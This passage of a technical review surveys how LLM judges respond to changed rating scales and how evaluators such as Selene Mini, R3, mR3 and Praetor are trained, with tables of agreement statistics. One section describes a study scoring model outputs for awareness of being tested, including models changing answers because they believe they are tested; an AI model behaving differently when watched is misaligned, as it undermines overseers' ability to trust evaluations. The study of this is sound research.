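For numerical scores, the disagreement between two scores is the square of their difference. Suppose a judge scores three responses twice each, giving the first 2 and 2, the second 3 and 4, and the third 5 and 5. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.33. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference across all possible pairs of the six scores, whichever response they belong to. That average is 3.8, so alpha is 1 − 0.33/3.8, or 0.91. An alpha of 0 means that two scores for the same response agree no better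 than two scores picked at random.

Mistral was more consistent than GPT-3.5, both within a scale and between scales, on every criterion except helpfulness, where GPT-3.5 matched it or did slightly better. Lee and colleagues conclude that strong proprietary models aren't necessarily consistent judges. For every model, scores from 1 to 5 agreed better with scores from 1 to 10 than with the agree/disagree options, and yes/no verdicts agreed poorly with scores from 1 to 10.

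The main results appear only in charts, but a smaller experiment on harmlessness gives exact figures for Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token.

| Alpha | Llama 2 7B, temperature 1.0 | Llama 2 7B, temperature 0.1 | GPT-4 Turbo, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated scores, 1-5 | 0.683 | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| Repeated scores, 1-10 | 0.801 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
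| Repeated scores, agree/disagree | 0.366 | 0.854 | 0.835 |
| Repeated scores, yes/no | 0.532 | 0.957 | 0.881 |
| 1-5 against 1-10 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.942 |
| 1-5 against agree/disagree | 0.054 | 0.254 | 0.908 |
| Yes/no against 1-10 | 0.059 | 0.213 | 0.788 |

At the higher temperature, Llama 2's scores out of 5 agreed with its scores out of 10 (0.678) about as well as with its own repeated scores out of 5 (0.683), so random variation alone could explain the disagreement between scales. At the lower temperature, Llama 2 gave almost identical scores each time on either numerical scale, but agreement between the two scales was still only 0.688, so the change of scale must have affected its scores. GPT-4 Turbo was far more consistent, so the conclusion about strong proprietary models applies only to GPT-3.5.

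The very low figures for the other two comparisons may exaggerate the problem. The published prompt names a criterion, such as harmlessness, and lists the permitted options, but it contains no statement for the judge to agree or disagree with, so "Agree" may have had no clear meaning for Llama 2. Alpha can also be low when nearly all yes/no verdicts are the same, because the disagreement expected by chance is then small and a few changed verdicts lower alpha sharply.

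The same study offers some evidence that averaging repeated scores helps. On harmlessness, Llama 2's correlation with GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.42 for single scores to 0.52 for the average of five. Mistral's correlation rose by only 0.01, as its scores rarely changed when repeated.

### A statistic that detects shifted scores

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured agreement between scales with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which falls when scores shift. They criticise the earlier study by Lee and colleagues for relying on Pearson correlations, but that study used them only to compare judges with GPT-4, and alpha also detects shifts.

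The version of the ICC for a single rater's scores is:

ICC = (M_I − M_E) / ( M_I + (k − 1)M_E + (k/n)(M_R − M_E) )

Here *n* is the number of items and *k* the number of raters. M_I measures how much the items' average scores differ, M_R how much the raters' averages differ, and M_E the variation that neither explains. In a comparison of scales, each scale takes the place of a rater, after its scores are converted to a common range.

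The two imaginary judges from the background section show the difference. The human grader gave five responses 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Judge A scored each response one point higher, and Judge B gave 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

| | M_I | M_R | M_E | Pearson | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and Judge A | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Human and Judge B | 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For Judge A, the ICC is 2/(2 + 0.4 × 2.5), or 0.67. The one-point shift enters the formula through M_R and puts Judge A's ICC slightly below Judge B's.

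### Six judges on three scales

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models on 5,497 items from six existing test sets. Each judge scored every item on scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100. Judges could give fractional scores on all three scales, so a 0-5 score could be as fine-grained as a 0-100 score. The table shows the ICC across the three scales for three of the open judges.

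| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.921 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.875 | 0.678 | 0.597 |
| Conversation (MT-bench) | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.479 |

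When the rating scale changed, the judges' scores stayed nearly the same on tasks with a fairly definite answer. On summaries and conversations, where quality is a matter of opinion, the smallest model's scores changed most. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, though. Mistral 7B was the steadiest of the three on toxicity and truthfulness, and DeepSeek, though much larger than Llama, was less steady on five of the six tasks.

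Unlike Lee and colleagues' design, the experiment includes no repeated scores on the same scale. All the judges ran at temperature 1, so some of the divergence on MT-bench may be ordinary randomness. The MT-bench prompt further complicates the comparison because its published version labels bands of scores from "Poor" (0 to 1) to "Excellent" (4.1 to 5). Those labels must have either changed with the scale or contradicted it.

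To find out which scale produced the closest agreement between judges and people, Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students score 150 of the items on all three scales, in sessions at least about a week apart. The ICC between the students' average score for each item and the six judges' average was 0.853 on the 0-5 scale, 0.840 on 0-100 and 0.805 on 0-10. Li and colleagues recommend 0-5 as the best scale overall.

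The evidence for 0-5 is modest. Three of the six judges agreed with the students at least as well on 0-100 as on 0-5. The best scale also varied by task, with 0-10 ahead on MT-bench and 0-100 ahead on sentence similarity, though each task had only 25 items. The students may partly explain the weak result for 0-10. The ICC among the six men dropped from 0.904 on 0-5 to 0.836 on 0-10, while the ICC among the six women hardly changed. The men's scores also lost more agreement with the judges than the women's did.

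Vaugrante and Hagendorff reached a different conclusion with ten newer models that rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. They converted every score to a 1-7 scale and compared it with the average of 10 or 15 human ratings. Judges that scored from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 had an average error of 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55 for judges that used whole numbers from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3. Rounding may explain the difference, because an average of ten ratings can be 4.6, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't match. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which removed that advantage.

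### Scores that stick to familiar numbers

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), none of whom worked on Prometheus, changed only the lowest and highest permitted scores in the prompt. They tried 13 ranges, some ordinary and some deliberately odd, and converted all the results to a 0-100 scale. The prompt did not describe what any score meant.

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, changing the scale from 0-5 to 0-10 moved 9.6% of 2,284 scores by more than 10 points out of 100. Changing it to 0.74-1.48 moved 24.0% of them that far. Scores for writing, conversation and following instructions moved more often than scores for mathematics, science and code, which fits the pattern Li and colleagues found. The language of the prompt mattered too. For code, the 0.74-1.48 scale moved 19.4% of scores with an English prompt and 47.4% with a Korean one.

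Some ranges seem to have caused so much trouble because the judge chose numbers that looked high without accounting for where the scale ended. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the responses a raw score of 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common score was 4.6, which converts to 90.

Telling the judge to reserve the top score for fully correct answers helped greatly on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. On the 6.2-7.2 scale, the share of mathematics scores that differed from the 0-5 result by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Listing every permitted score helped less than this instruction.

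The researchers compared the 0-5 scale with the 0.74-1.48 scale for all 17 judges, using science and mathematics questions. These are the results for ten of the judges, given as the share of scores that moved by more than 10 or 20 points out of 100.

| Judge | More than 10 points | More than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (proprietary) | 12.7% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.7% | 2.5% |
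| Qwen3-32B | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) | 38.7% | 19.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.1% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 92.6% |

Open models were among both the steadiest and the least steady judges. Larger models were usually steadier than smaller ones from the same family, but Qwen3-8B was steadier than Qwen3-32B. Almost every score from the two Llama models changed, possibly because 1 is the only whole number on the scale from 0.74 to 1.48. If a judge wrote "1" for an excellent answer, the converted score would fall from 100 to 35.

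Nobody would choose such a range in practice, so these results show what happens in an extreme case and don't predict the effect of a 1-10 scale. Even the odd ranges had little effect on rankings. When GPT-5-mini graded eight models on two of the tests, their order was the same on all six scales that Kim and colleagues compared.

### How much of the movement is rounding

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) used more ordinary scales in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. Five current models, three of them open, scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either whole numbers or fractions, and either did or did not include negative numbers. When two scales differed in only one of these respects, scores converted to a range from 0 to 1 differed by about 0.10 on average. Roughly a fifth of the texts also changed category when the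 researchers divided that range into low, middle and high.

Rounding makes some of this movement unavoidable. On a scale with *m* points, the gap between neighbouring points is 1/(m − 1) of the range. If the judge's unrounded scores are spread evenly, rounding to the nearest point moves them by a quarter of that gap on average, which is 0.125 for a 3-point scale and 0.0125 for a 21-point scale. In the experiment, switching between fractions and whole numbers moved scores by 0.146 on 3-point scales, slightly more than rounding alone would. On 21-point scales, it moved them by 0.078, about six times as much as rounding would. Randomness may account for part of the rest, because the models ran with their usual sampling settings.

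Toxicity scores were the most sensitive to changes in the scale. Depending on the change, 29% to 40% of texts switched toxicity category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Negative numbers caused the most problems. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, without the neutral midpoint that sentiment has. Jo and colleagues found that models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even on scales where 0 was the midpoint, which pushed their ratings up. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw the same effect on their seven-point scale from −3 to 3, where judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Longer prompts that explained what each score meant reduced this overrating.

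The rubrics that Jo and colleagues tried made almost no difference. The one for toxicity, for example, listed several aspects for the judge to score before giving a final score. The rubrics described what to look for but didn't tie the aspects to particular numbers, which may be why they had so little effect on how the judge used the scale.

### When the descriptions change as well

A new rating scale usually comes with new wording. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had GPT-5.4 score 30,000 texts by open models on how strongly each text showed awareness of being tested. The judge scored every text twice, first from 0 to 3 and then from 0 to 100.

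For the instruction-tuned versions of the open model Olmo 3, the first prompt produced scores above zero for 2.5% to 6.1% of texts. The second prompt did so for 57% to 67%, and most of those scores were close to 98. No formula could convert one set of scores into the other.

The range was only one of four differences between the prompts. The 0-3 prompt described every score, while the 0-100 prompt described only the two ends. The 0-3 prompt also included an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. A 3 required the model to change its answer because it believed someone was testing it, whereas a 100 required only explicit awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences.

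The examples suggest that the scores differed because of the scales' descriptions more than their numbers. In most of the disagreements, the text discussed a role the model had to play, such as a store manager hiding the reason for a closure. The 0-3 prompt included a rule to ignore reasoning unrelated to being tested, and the judge gave these texts a 0. The 0-100 prompt had no such rule. Of 80 texts that scored 0 on the first scale and at least 75 on the second, only four explicitly mentioned a test.

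### The missing test of fine-tuned evaluators

None of these studies included a fine-tuned evaluator. No published experiment appears to compare Prometheus or a similar evaluator with its base model on a rating scale the evaluator wasn't trained to use, though one may exist.

The cross-tests by Huang and colleagues come closest to testing a change of rating scale, but they also changed the number of responses in the prompt. For scores, they used Pearson correlations, which would be the same whether an evaluator asked for a score out of 10 used that scale or scored out of 5.

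A proper test would give the same responses to Prometheus and Llama-2-Chat, or to Prometheus 2 and the Mistral model it came from. Both models would score each response from 1 to 5 and then on several other scales, such as 1-3, 1-10 and yes/no. Each model would also have to score the responses twice on the same scale, to show how much its scores vary when the scale doesn't change.

Changing the scale in the Prometheus prompt requires edits in several places. The prompt that Kim and colleagues published includes descriptions of the five scores, two statements of the range, and two statements that the reference answer earns a 5. An experimenter who changed only one of these would be testing how the evaluator handles a contradiction. Testing the 1-10 scale both with ten new descriptions and with none would also help separate the effect of the numbers from that of the wording.

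Counting the scores that fall outside the new scale would catch some failures. An evaluator that still scores out of 5, for example, will write 4s or 5s on a 1-3 scale. On a 1-10 scale, however, all its scores are valid, so this count would be zero and constrained decoding would change nothing. Counting the levels that the judge never uses would reveal this failure. If hundreds of responses of varied quality produce no score above 5, the judge is almost certainly ignoring the new scale.

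The last measure is agreement with human scores on the new scale. In this invented example, people scored five responses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of 10.

| Evaluator | Scores | Off the scale | Pearson | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still scores out of 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Uses the new scale, with small errors | 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The Pearson correlation slightly favours the evaluator that ignored the instruction, while the ICC clearly favours the other one.

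Subtracting the base model's drop in ICC from the evaluator's leaves the part due to fine-tuning. For example, if the evaluator's ICC falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and the base model's falls from 0.55 to 0.45, fine-tuning accounts for 0.20 of the evaluator's 0.30 drop. The evaluator would still be the better judge on the new scale, as Prometheus 2 was when its prompt lacked a reference answer.

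## Selene Mini and R3: training on many formats and scales

Narrow training, rather than fine-tuning itself, may be what makes an evaluator rigid. Prometheus was trained on only one scale, and Huang and colleagues blamed training on a single task for turning evaluators into classifiers. Neither case shows what training on many tasks would do. More varied prompts had already helped JudgeLM and the puzzle-playing models of Lin and colleagues. Kim and colleagues covered two formats by merging separately trained evaluators, while other developers put many formats into a single training set.

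### Selene Mini's training data

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an open evaluator that the company Atla released in January 2025. Atla fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. Some examples ask for a choice between two responses, occasionally allowing a tie. Others ask for a label such as yes or no, and the rest ask for a score on a scale such as 1-5 or 1-7.

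Each example has one prompt and two outputs, a chosen one with the correct verdict and a rejected one with a wrong verdict. For a yes/no question, the wrong verdict is the opposite label. For a score from 1 to 5, it is at least two points away from the correct score. A language model then wrote a critique to justify each verdict. Atla left the critiques out of 30% of the examples.

The training loss has two parts. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rewards the model for preferring the chosen output to the rejected one. The second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen output. With *x* for the prompt, *c* and *r* for the chosen and rejected outputs, *p* for the model in training and *p₀* for the model before training:

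m = β × [ log( p(c | x) / p₀(c | x) ) − log( p(r | x) / p₀(r | x) ) ]

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) ) − α × log p(c | x)

The margin *m* grows when training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. The constant β scales the margin, and α, which Atla fixed at 1, weights the second part.

The second part of the loss penalises making the correct output less likely, which the first part does not always do because *m* depends only on a difference. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen output by 2 and that of the rejected output by 10. Then *m* rises from 0 to 0.8 and the first part of the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although the correct output is now about seven times less likely than before.

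In a scored example, the chosen and rejected scores are on the same scale, so the preference part teaches the model to judge better, not to follow the sentence about the scale. The model can learn to follow that sentence only from the mixture of prompts. In the toy model with two weights, adding ten-point prompts to the training set would fix the judge's behaviour on both scales but not on a third. The model might also learn to tell the scales apart by other cues, such as a distinctive layout if all the 1-7 examples came from one dataset.

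### Better than its base model, least of all on yes/no questions

Atla tested Selene Mini and its base model on 11 public benchmarks and two sets of expert judgments. The first three rows below are averages of the published results.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Selene Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (three benchmarks, Pearson correlation) | 0.468 | 0.648 |
| Pairs (six benchmarks, accuracy) | 68.8% | 77.5% |
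| Yes/no labels (two benchmarks, accuracy) | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| Medical conversations (accuracy) | 64% | 74% |
| Financial answers (accuracy) | 66.4% | 71.7% |

Selene Mini improved on its base model in 10 of the 11 benchmarks. Its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.8% on the other, a set of long answers to questions. Across the three kinds of benchmark, Selene Mini averaged 0.756, slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini at 0.743. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model with no evaluator training, averaged 0.782.

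The gain on yes/no questions was small because the untrained model was already good at them. These results show no evidence that training on a mixture of formats reduced the model's ability to use any one of them.

### Prometheus 2 on yes/no questions

The same comparison includes the smaller Prometheus 2, which Kim and colleagues trained on scoring and pairwise comparison but not on yes/no labels. It was right 48.6% of the time on InfoBench, which tests whether a response meets the requirements of a request, and 38.6% on LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether documents support a claim. This looks like direct evidence that an evaluator fails on a format it was not trained on.

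Part of the failure may be due to formatting, because Atla counts unreadable verdicts as wrong. A judge whose readable verdicts were right 75% of the time would score 38.6% if about half of all its verdicts were unreadable. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts were unreadable. It also marks this model's figures as taken from earlier reports, so the prompts may have differed.

In an appendix to the paper, the larger Prometheus 2, trained on the same two formats, scored 87.9% and 67.7% on these tests. Training only on scores and pairs therefore doesn't prevent an evaluator from answering yes/no questions. The larger model may have done better because it had more general ability, but the comparison leaves out both of the original Mistral models, so it doesn't show how much ability each evaluator lost.

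### What Atla tested as promptability

Atla presents Selene Mini as highly "promptable", meaning that it judges well while following whatever instructions the prompt contains. This property is close to steerability, and the paper gives three kinds of evidence that Selene Mini has it.

The medical and financial tests are the most useful. The medical test used expert-labelled conversations between a model acting as a doctor and another acting as a patient. The judge had to say, for example, whether the patient was using medical terminology, and training raised accuracy on that question from 79% to 92%. Selene Mini beat its base model with the same prompt, on criteria that were unfamiliar but presented in a familiar form. Huang and colleagues found no such benefit from fine-tuning, except in one case, when they gave Auto-J and Prometheus prompts about a single quality.

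In a second test, Atla rewrote the RewardBench prompt in Markdown, in JSON and with simpler instructions, and tried a version in which the judge first listed the pros and cons of each response. Selene Mini outperformed its base model with every version. But RewardBench consists of pairs, and every prompt required a choice between A and B. The test shows that Selene Mini can handle prompt changes that shouldn't affect its verdict, but it doesn't measure steerability, which is the ability to change the verdict when the instructions call for it.

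The third was a public website run by Atla, where visitors voted for the better of two judges' outputs. An early version of Selene Mini ranked first of 26 judges there in January 2025.

None of this tests a new rating scale, even though Atla had interviewed more than 100 users and found that they preferred scores to pairwise choices. The paper gives the example of rating hallucination severity from 0 to 2 but reports no result on that scale. The three scoring benchmarks wouldn't reveal a judge that used the wrong range either, because they report Pearson correlations.

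### R3: the permitted verdicts as part of the prompt

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to flexibility by including in every prompt a rubric that defines each permitted verdict. The model reasons at length, then writes a short explanation and one of those verdicts. The researchers call R3 "rubric-agnostic" because a user can supply any rubric without retraining the model.

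The training set is small. The researchers sampled 20,000 varied examples from a pool of more than 4 million and had the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judge each one. They discarded the examples it judged incorrectly, which left about 14,000. For a smaller version, they also discarded the examples that Qwen3-4B judged correctly in all five attempts without reasoning, which left about 4,000. They fine-tuned several open models to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and verdicts.

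R3 is trained to give only three kinds of verdict: a whole number from 1 to 5, a choice between "Response 1" and "Response 2", or true or false. In the larger training set, about 78% of the examples compare two responses, 16% ask for a score and 6% ask for true or false. The tests use the same three kinds of verdict, so R3 was never tested on an unfamiliar scale.

The researchers argue that every test item nevertheless requires R3 to apply a rubric it has not seen. That is true of the scored items, whose rubrics describe five levels of one quality. But the rubrics for pairs and true/false items come from three stock wordings, such as "Response 1 is the preferred choice over Response 2". These wordings don't include a criterion for judging the responses. If the prompt gives one, it appears elsewhere.

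### Large gains for weak judges, small ones for strong judges

The table shows results for four of the base models before and after R3 training on the larger set. RM-Bench contains pairs, and FeedbackBench is the in-domain test for Prometheus, measured here by Kendall's tau. In the last two tests, the model answers true or false. One covers whether a news summary is faithful to its article, and the other covers whether the answer to a difficult reasoning problem (from a collection called BBH) is correct.

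| Model | RM-Bench | FeedbackBench | Faithfulness | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before / after | 58.9% / 75.2% | 0.66 / 0.70 | 57.3% / 67.5% | 59.9% / 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, before / after | 74.0% / 80.6% | 0.67 / 0.68 | 75.9% / 66.7% | 89.0% / 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, before / after | 72.4% / 81.4% | 0.67 / 0.71 | 72.5% / 65.8% | 90.9% / 90.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, before / after | 81.5% / 84.0% | 0.67 / 0.72 | 70.2% / 68.5% | 91.8% / 92.1% |
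| Prometheus 2 7B | 55.0% | 0.79 | 60.7% | 54.0% |
| Selene Mini | – | 0.78 | 56.4% | 58.2% |

The older Qwen2.5-7B improved greatly on three of the four tests. The Qwen3 models, which could already reason before answering, improved on pairwise comparisons but hardly at all on BBH. They could already give true/false verdicts when prompted.

All three Qwen3 models got worse on faithfulness, by two to nine points. They had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 60.4% on this test, so they may have picked up its weaker standard. Anugraha and colleagues point out that R3 beat DeepSeek-R1 and Prometheus 2 on faithfulness, but don't discuss the decline from the base models.

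BBH is a useful outside check on Selene Mini. Guessing would score about 50%, because each problem appears once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. Although Selene Mini was trained to give yes/no verdicts, it beat Prometheus 2 by only four points and did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't trained as a judge. Selene Mini probably struggles to solve the problems themselves, which training on a verdict format doesn't teach.

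### Training on one format at a time

The best test of whether narrow data causes rigidity is an ablation in the R3 paper. Anugraha and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B on one format at a time, and on all three formats with the rubrics or the reasoning removed. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones.

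| Training data | RM-Bench (pairs) | RewardBench (pairs) | BBH (true/false) | MMLU-STEM (true/false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 88.7% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| All three formats | 83.5% | 90.2% | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| Pairs only | 82.1% | 90.2% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| Scores only | 80.0% | 86.0% | 90.1% | 93.4% |
| True/false only | 81.6% | 88.8% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| All three, no rubrics | 76.3% | 87.9% | 85.1% | 91.9% |
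| All three, no reasoning | 71.2% | 82.6% | 79.8% | 88.2% |

The model trained only on pairs did almost as well on true/false questions as the model trained on everything. Training only on scores lowered results on pairs by one to three points compared with the untrained model, which is a slight trade-off. If narrow data were enough to make an evaluator rigid, these models should have done much worse on the formats they weren't trained on.

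Keeping the reasoning mattered far more for R3 than mixing the formats. The model trained without reasoning practised all three formats but still scored below the untrained model on every test, by 12 points on BBH. It had presumably learned to answer without reasoning first, which undid its base model's main strength. Training on written-out reasoning also helped Lin and colleagues' models adapt to changed rules.

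The result may not apply to evaluators from 2023. Prometheus started from a much weaker model, and its developers trained it on 100,000 examples, about seven times as many as in R3's larger set. LoRA may also have preserved the base model's abilities. The paper doesn't give the size of each single-format set, but the larger set's 14,000 examples include only about 750 true/false items, perhaps too few to do much harm.

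R3 scores about seven points lower on both RM-Bench and BBH without rubrics, which suggests that it uses them. The size of the drop is surprising because the stock rubrics for those two tests contain so little information. If the researchers trained without rubrics but left them in the test prompts, the mismatch could explain some of the loss.

### Reinforcement learning

R3 learns by imitating another model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own reasoning, and training rewards it when the verdict is correct. This might preserve more of the original model's flexibility, since it doesn't have to copy another model's style.

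Anugraha and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 14,000 examples. Reinforcement learning scored slightly higher on most tests, including RM-Bench (83.8% against 83.5%) and faithfulness (70.7% against 69.2%), but it took about 112 GPU hours, compared with 8 for the other method. Both versions were trained on the same formats and tested on the same benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better on new formats.

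RM-R1, an open evaluator, was trained by reinforcement learning only to compare pairs. The researchers left it out of their scoring and true/false tests, saying it doesn't support those formats. It might still handle them, since the version of R3 trained only on pairs did well on true/false questions.

### mR3: many languages but few scales

*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) extended R3 to 72 languages with 100,000 training examples. The open model gpt-oss-120b supplied the reasoning for these examples. Each mR3 prompt contains a JSON schema that lists the permitted verdicts. The schema resembles those used for constrained decoding, but it is only part of the prompt text, so the model can still produce output that violates it.

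| Evaluator | Verdicts in training | Verdicts in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Selene Mini | A or B, sometimes a tie; labels such as yes/no; scores on scales such as 1-5 and 1-7 | A or B; yes/no; scores |
| R3 | Response 1 or 2; true/false; 1-5 | The same three |
| mR3 | A or B; true/false and similar labels; one of four options; 1-7 | The same, without 1-7 |

The 1-7 scale in mR3 measures how much better one response is than another, with 4 meaning that they are about equal. The researchers define scoring in general as giving a single response any whole number, but none of the six training sources they describe seems to ask for that. A model could also learn which kind of verdict to give from the candidates' names alone, because prompts for the 1-7 scale call them "Response 1" and "Response 2", while prompts for a simple choice call them "Assistant A" and "Assistant B".

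The trained models improved fairly consistently on their base models. Training raised Qwen3-14B from 89.7% to 90.8% on RewardBench, from 84.3% to 86.1% on a multilingual set of pairs, and from 93.5% to 94.0% at recognising correct solutions to mathematics problems. The largest gain was in detecting toxic text, where its F1 score rose from 78.4 to 90.2. Anugraha and colleagues left Prometheus out of the mathematics and toxicity tests because it supports only a 1-5 scale, although the earlier R3 study had tested Prometheus 2 on true/false questions.

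The most interesting result for steerability is that mR3's training improved judging in Telugu, a language absent from its training data. With both the grading prompt and its reasoning in Telugu, Qwen3-4B judged 61.8% of the mathematics solutions correctly before training and 82.4% afterwards. On questions in four unfamiliar languages, including Telugu, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 54.4%.

Training on prompts in 72 languages thus carried over to languages outside the set, as training with random names for moves had done in the puzzle games. R3 and mR3 each use only one numerical scale. A comparable training set for scales would use dozens of ranges, each with several layouts and kinds of task, and would hold some ranges back for the test.

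### Praetor: criteria for each question, and a clue about scales

In *Praetor*, Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) varied the criteria instead. Language models wrote a separate set of criteria for every question, whereas Auto-J's developers had written one set for each kind of task. The researchers then filtered out those that didn't fit. The training set has about 947,000 judgments in Chinese and English, some with criteria and some without. When a prompt has none, the model must write suitable criteria before it judges. The researchers added 300,000 ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's general abilities.

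Praetor's base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over six tests, the share of pairs on which the judge was right in both orders rose from 50.9% to 65.7%. Two ablations bear on flexibility:

| Training data | Correlation on scores | Pairs right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.76 | 65.7% |
| No general instruction data | 0.72 | 63.5% |
| Criteria shared by each kind of task | 0.73 | 63.4% |

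Both changes lowered accuracy slightly. Leng and colleagues conclude that general instruction data helps an evaluator keep following instructions, though the tests measure accuracy rather than instruction-following. Writing criteria to suit each question may also let an evaluator guess them from the question, a shortcut that Prometheus had too.

The study also comes closest to testing fine-tuned evaluators on an unfamiliar scale. Auto-J and CritiqueLLM give scores out of 10, while the benchmarks used five-point scales. Both evaluators' scores had ordinary correlations with the correct scores but were far off in absolute terms. CritiqueLLM missed by about two points on average, compared with about half a point to a point for Qwen2.5-7B, which was not fine-tuned as an evaluator. Leng and colleagues call this "mode fixation" and say it weakens instruction following. They report similar trends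 on several other scales.

The gap is about what one would expect if CritiqueLLM kept scoring out of 10, since converting evenly spread five-point scores to that scale raises them by 2.5 points on average. But the researchers ran each specialised evaluator with its original prompt template. If CritiqueLLM's template asked for a score out of 10, the model was following its instructions, and the mistake was comparing its scores with five-point ones. The main results therefore confirm that these evaluators come with a fixed scale, but not that they would ignore a request to use a different one.

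### How well judges carry out a human rubric

All these evaluators learned from rubrics that language models had at least partly written or rephrased. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with rubrics written by people. It has 1,147 pairs of responses, chosen so that the worse response often looks better or has a mistake hidden in its reasoning. For each request, experts wrote two to ten yes/no checks without seeing the responses. For a walking tour for elderly people, one check might be whether the route includes places to rest.

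Each judge worked with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human one. These are the accuracies of five prompted judges:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (proprietary) | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (proprietary) | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
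| GPT-4o-mini (proprietary) | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |

Adding the human rubric raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 46 points, so it must have changed at least 46% of the model's verdicts. On safety questions, where the human rubrics spell out when a model should refuse, its accuracy was 31.3% with its own rubric and 95.0% with the human one. Open models with no evaluator training can therefore respond strongly to a change in the criteria, and the two in the table did so at least as well as the proprietary models. In 2023, by contrast, Llama 2 70B kept choosing the helpful answer even when the request asked for an unhelpful one.

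The human rubrics always favour the better response, so a judge might benefit from using them as hints without following them strictly. A harder test would be to reverse some of the checks and see whether the verdicts also reverse.

The benchmark tested fine-tuned judges only without the human rubrics. RM-R1 scored 44.6%, Self-Taught Evaluator 44.3%, and FARE, built on gpt-oss-20b, 54.5%. These results therefore can't show whether evaluator training makes a judge better or worse at applying a rubric, although the rubrics needed to test this already exist.

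Even with the right rubric, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time. Some of those errors come from disagreements about which response is better, but Zhang and colleagues also found judges that read a rubric correctly and then didn't apply it. One request was for complete replacement code. The judge noted that the second response failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Another judge weighted every check equally and picked the response that passed more of them. When both responses passed every check, a third judge made up a criterion to choose between them. The researchers suggest marking which checks are binding and giving explicit weights to the rest.

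## RubriX and yes/no checklists: moving the scale out of the generated text

If the judge only answers yes or no to each criterion, ordinary software can weight the answers, add them up and report the total on any scale. The judge's prompt doesn't mention the scale, so the judge can't use the wrong one. RubriX, an open evaluator from October 2026, also works without a scale instruction. It compares the response with a written description of each score and returns a probability for each description.

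### Adding up yes/no answers

Let *w* be the weight of a criterion, and let *z* be 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Then:

R = Σ (w × z) / Σ w, summed over all the criteria

score = lowest + (highest − lowest) × R

Here is an invented checklist for the answer "Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air bounces the blue part around the sky the most."

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Probability of yes |
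|---|---|---|---|
| Says that sunlight contains many colours | 3 | Yes | 0.95 |
| Says that air scatters blue light the most | 3 | Yes | 0.90 |
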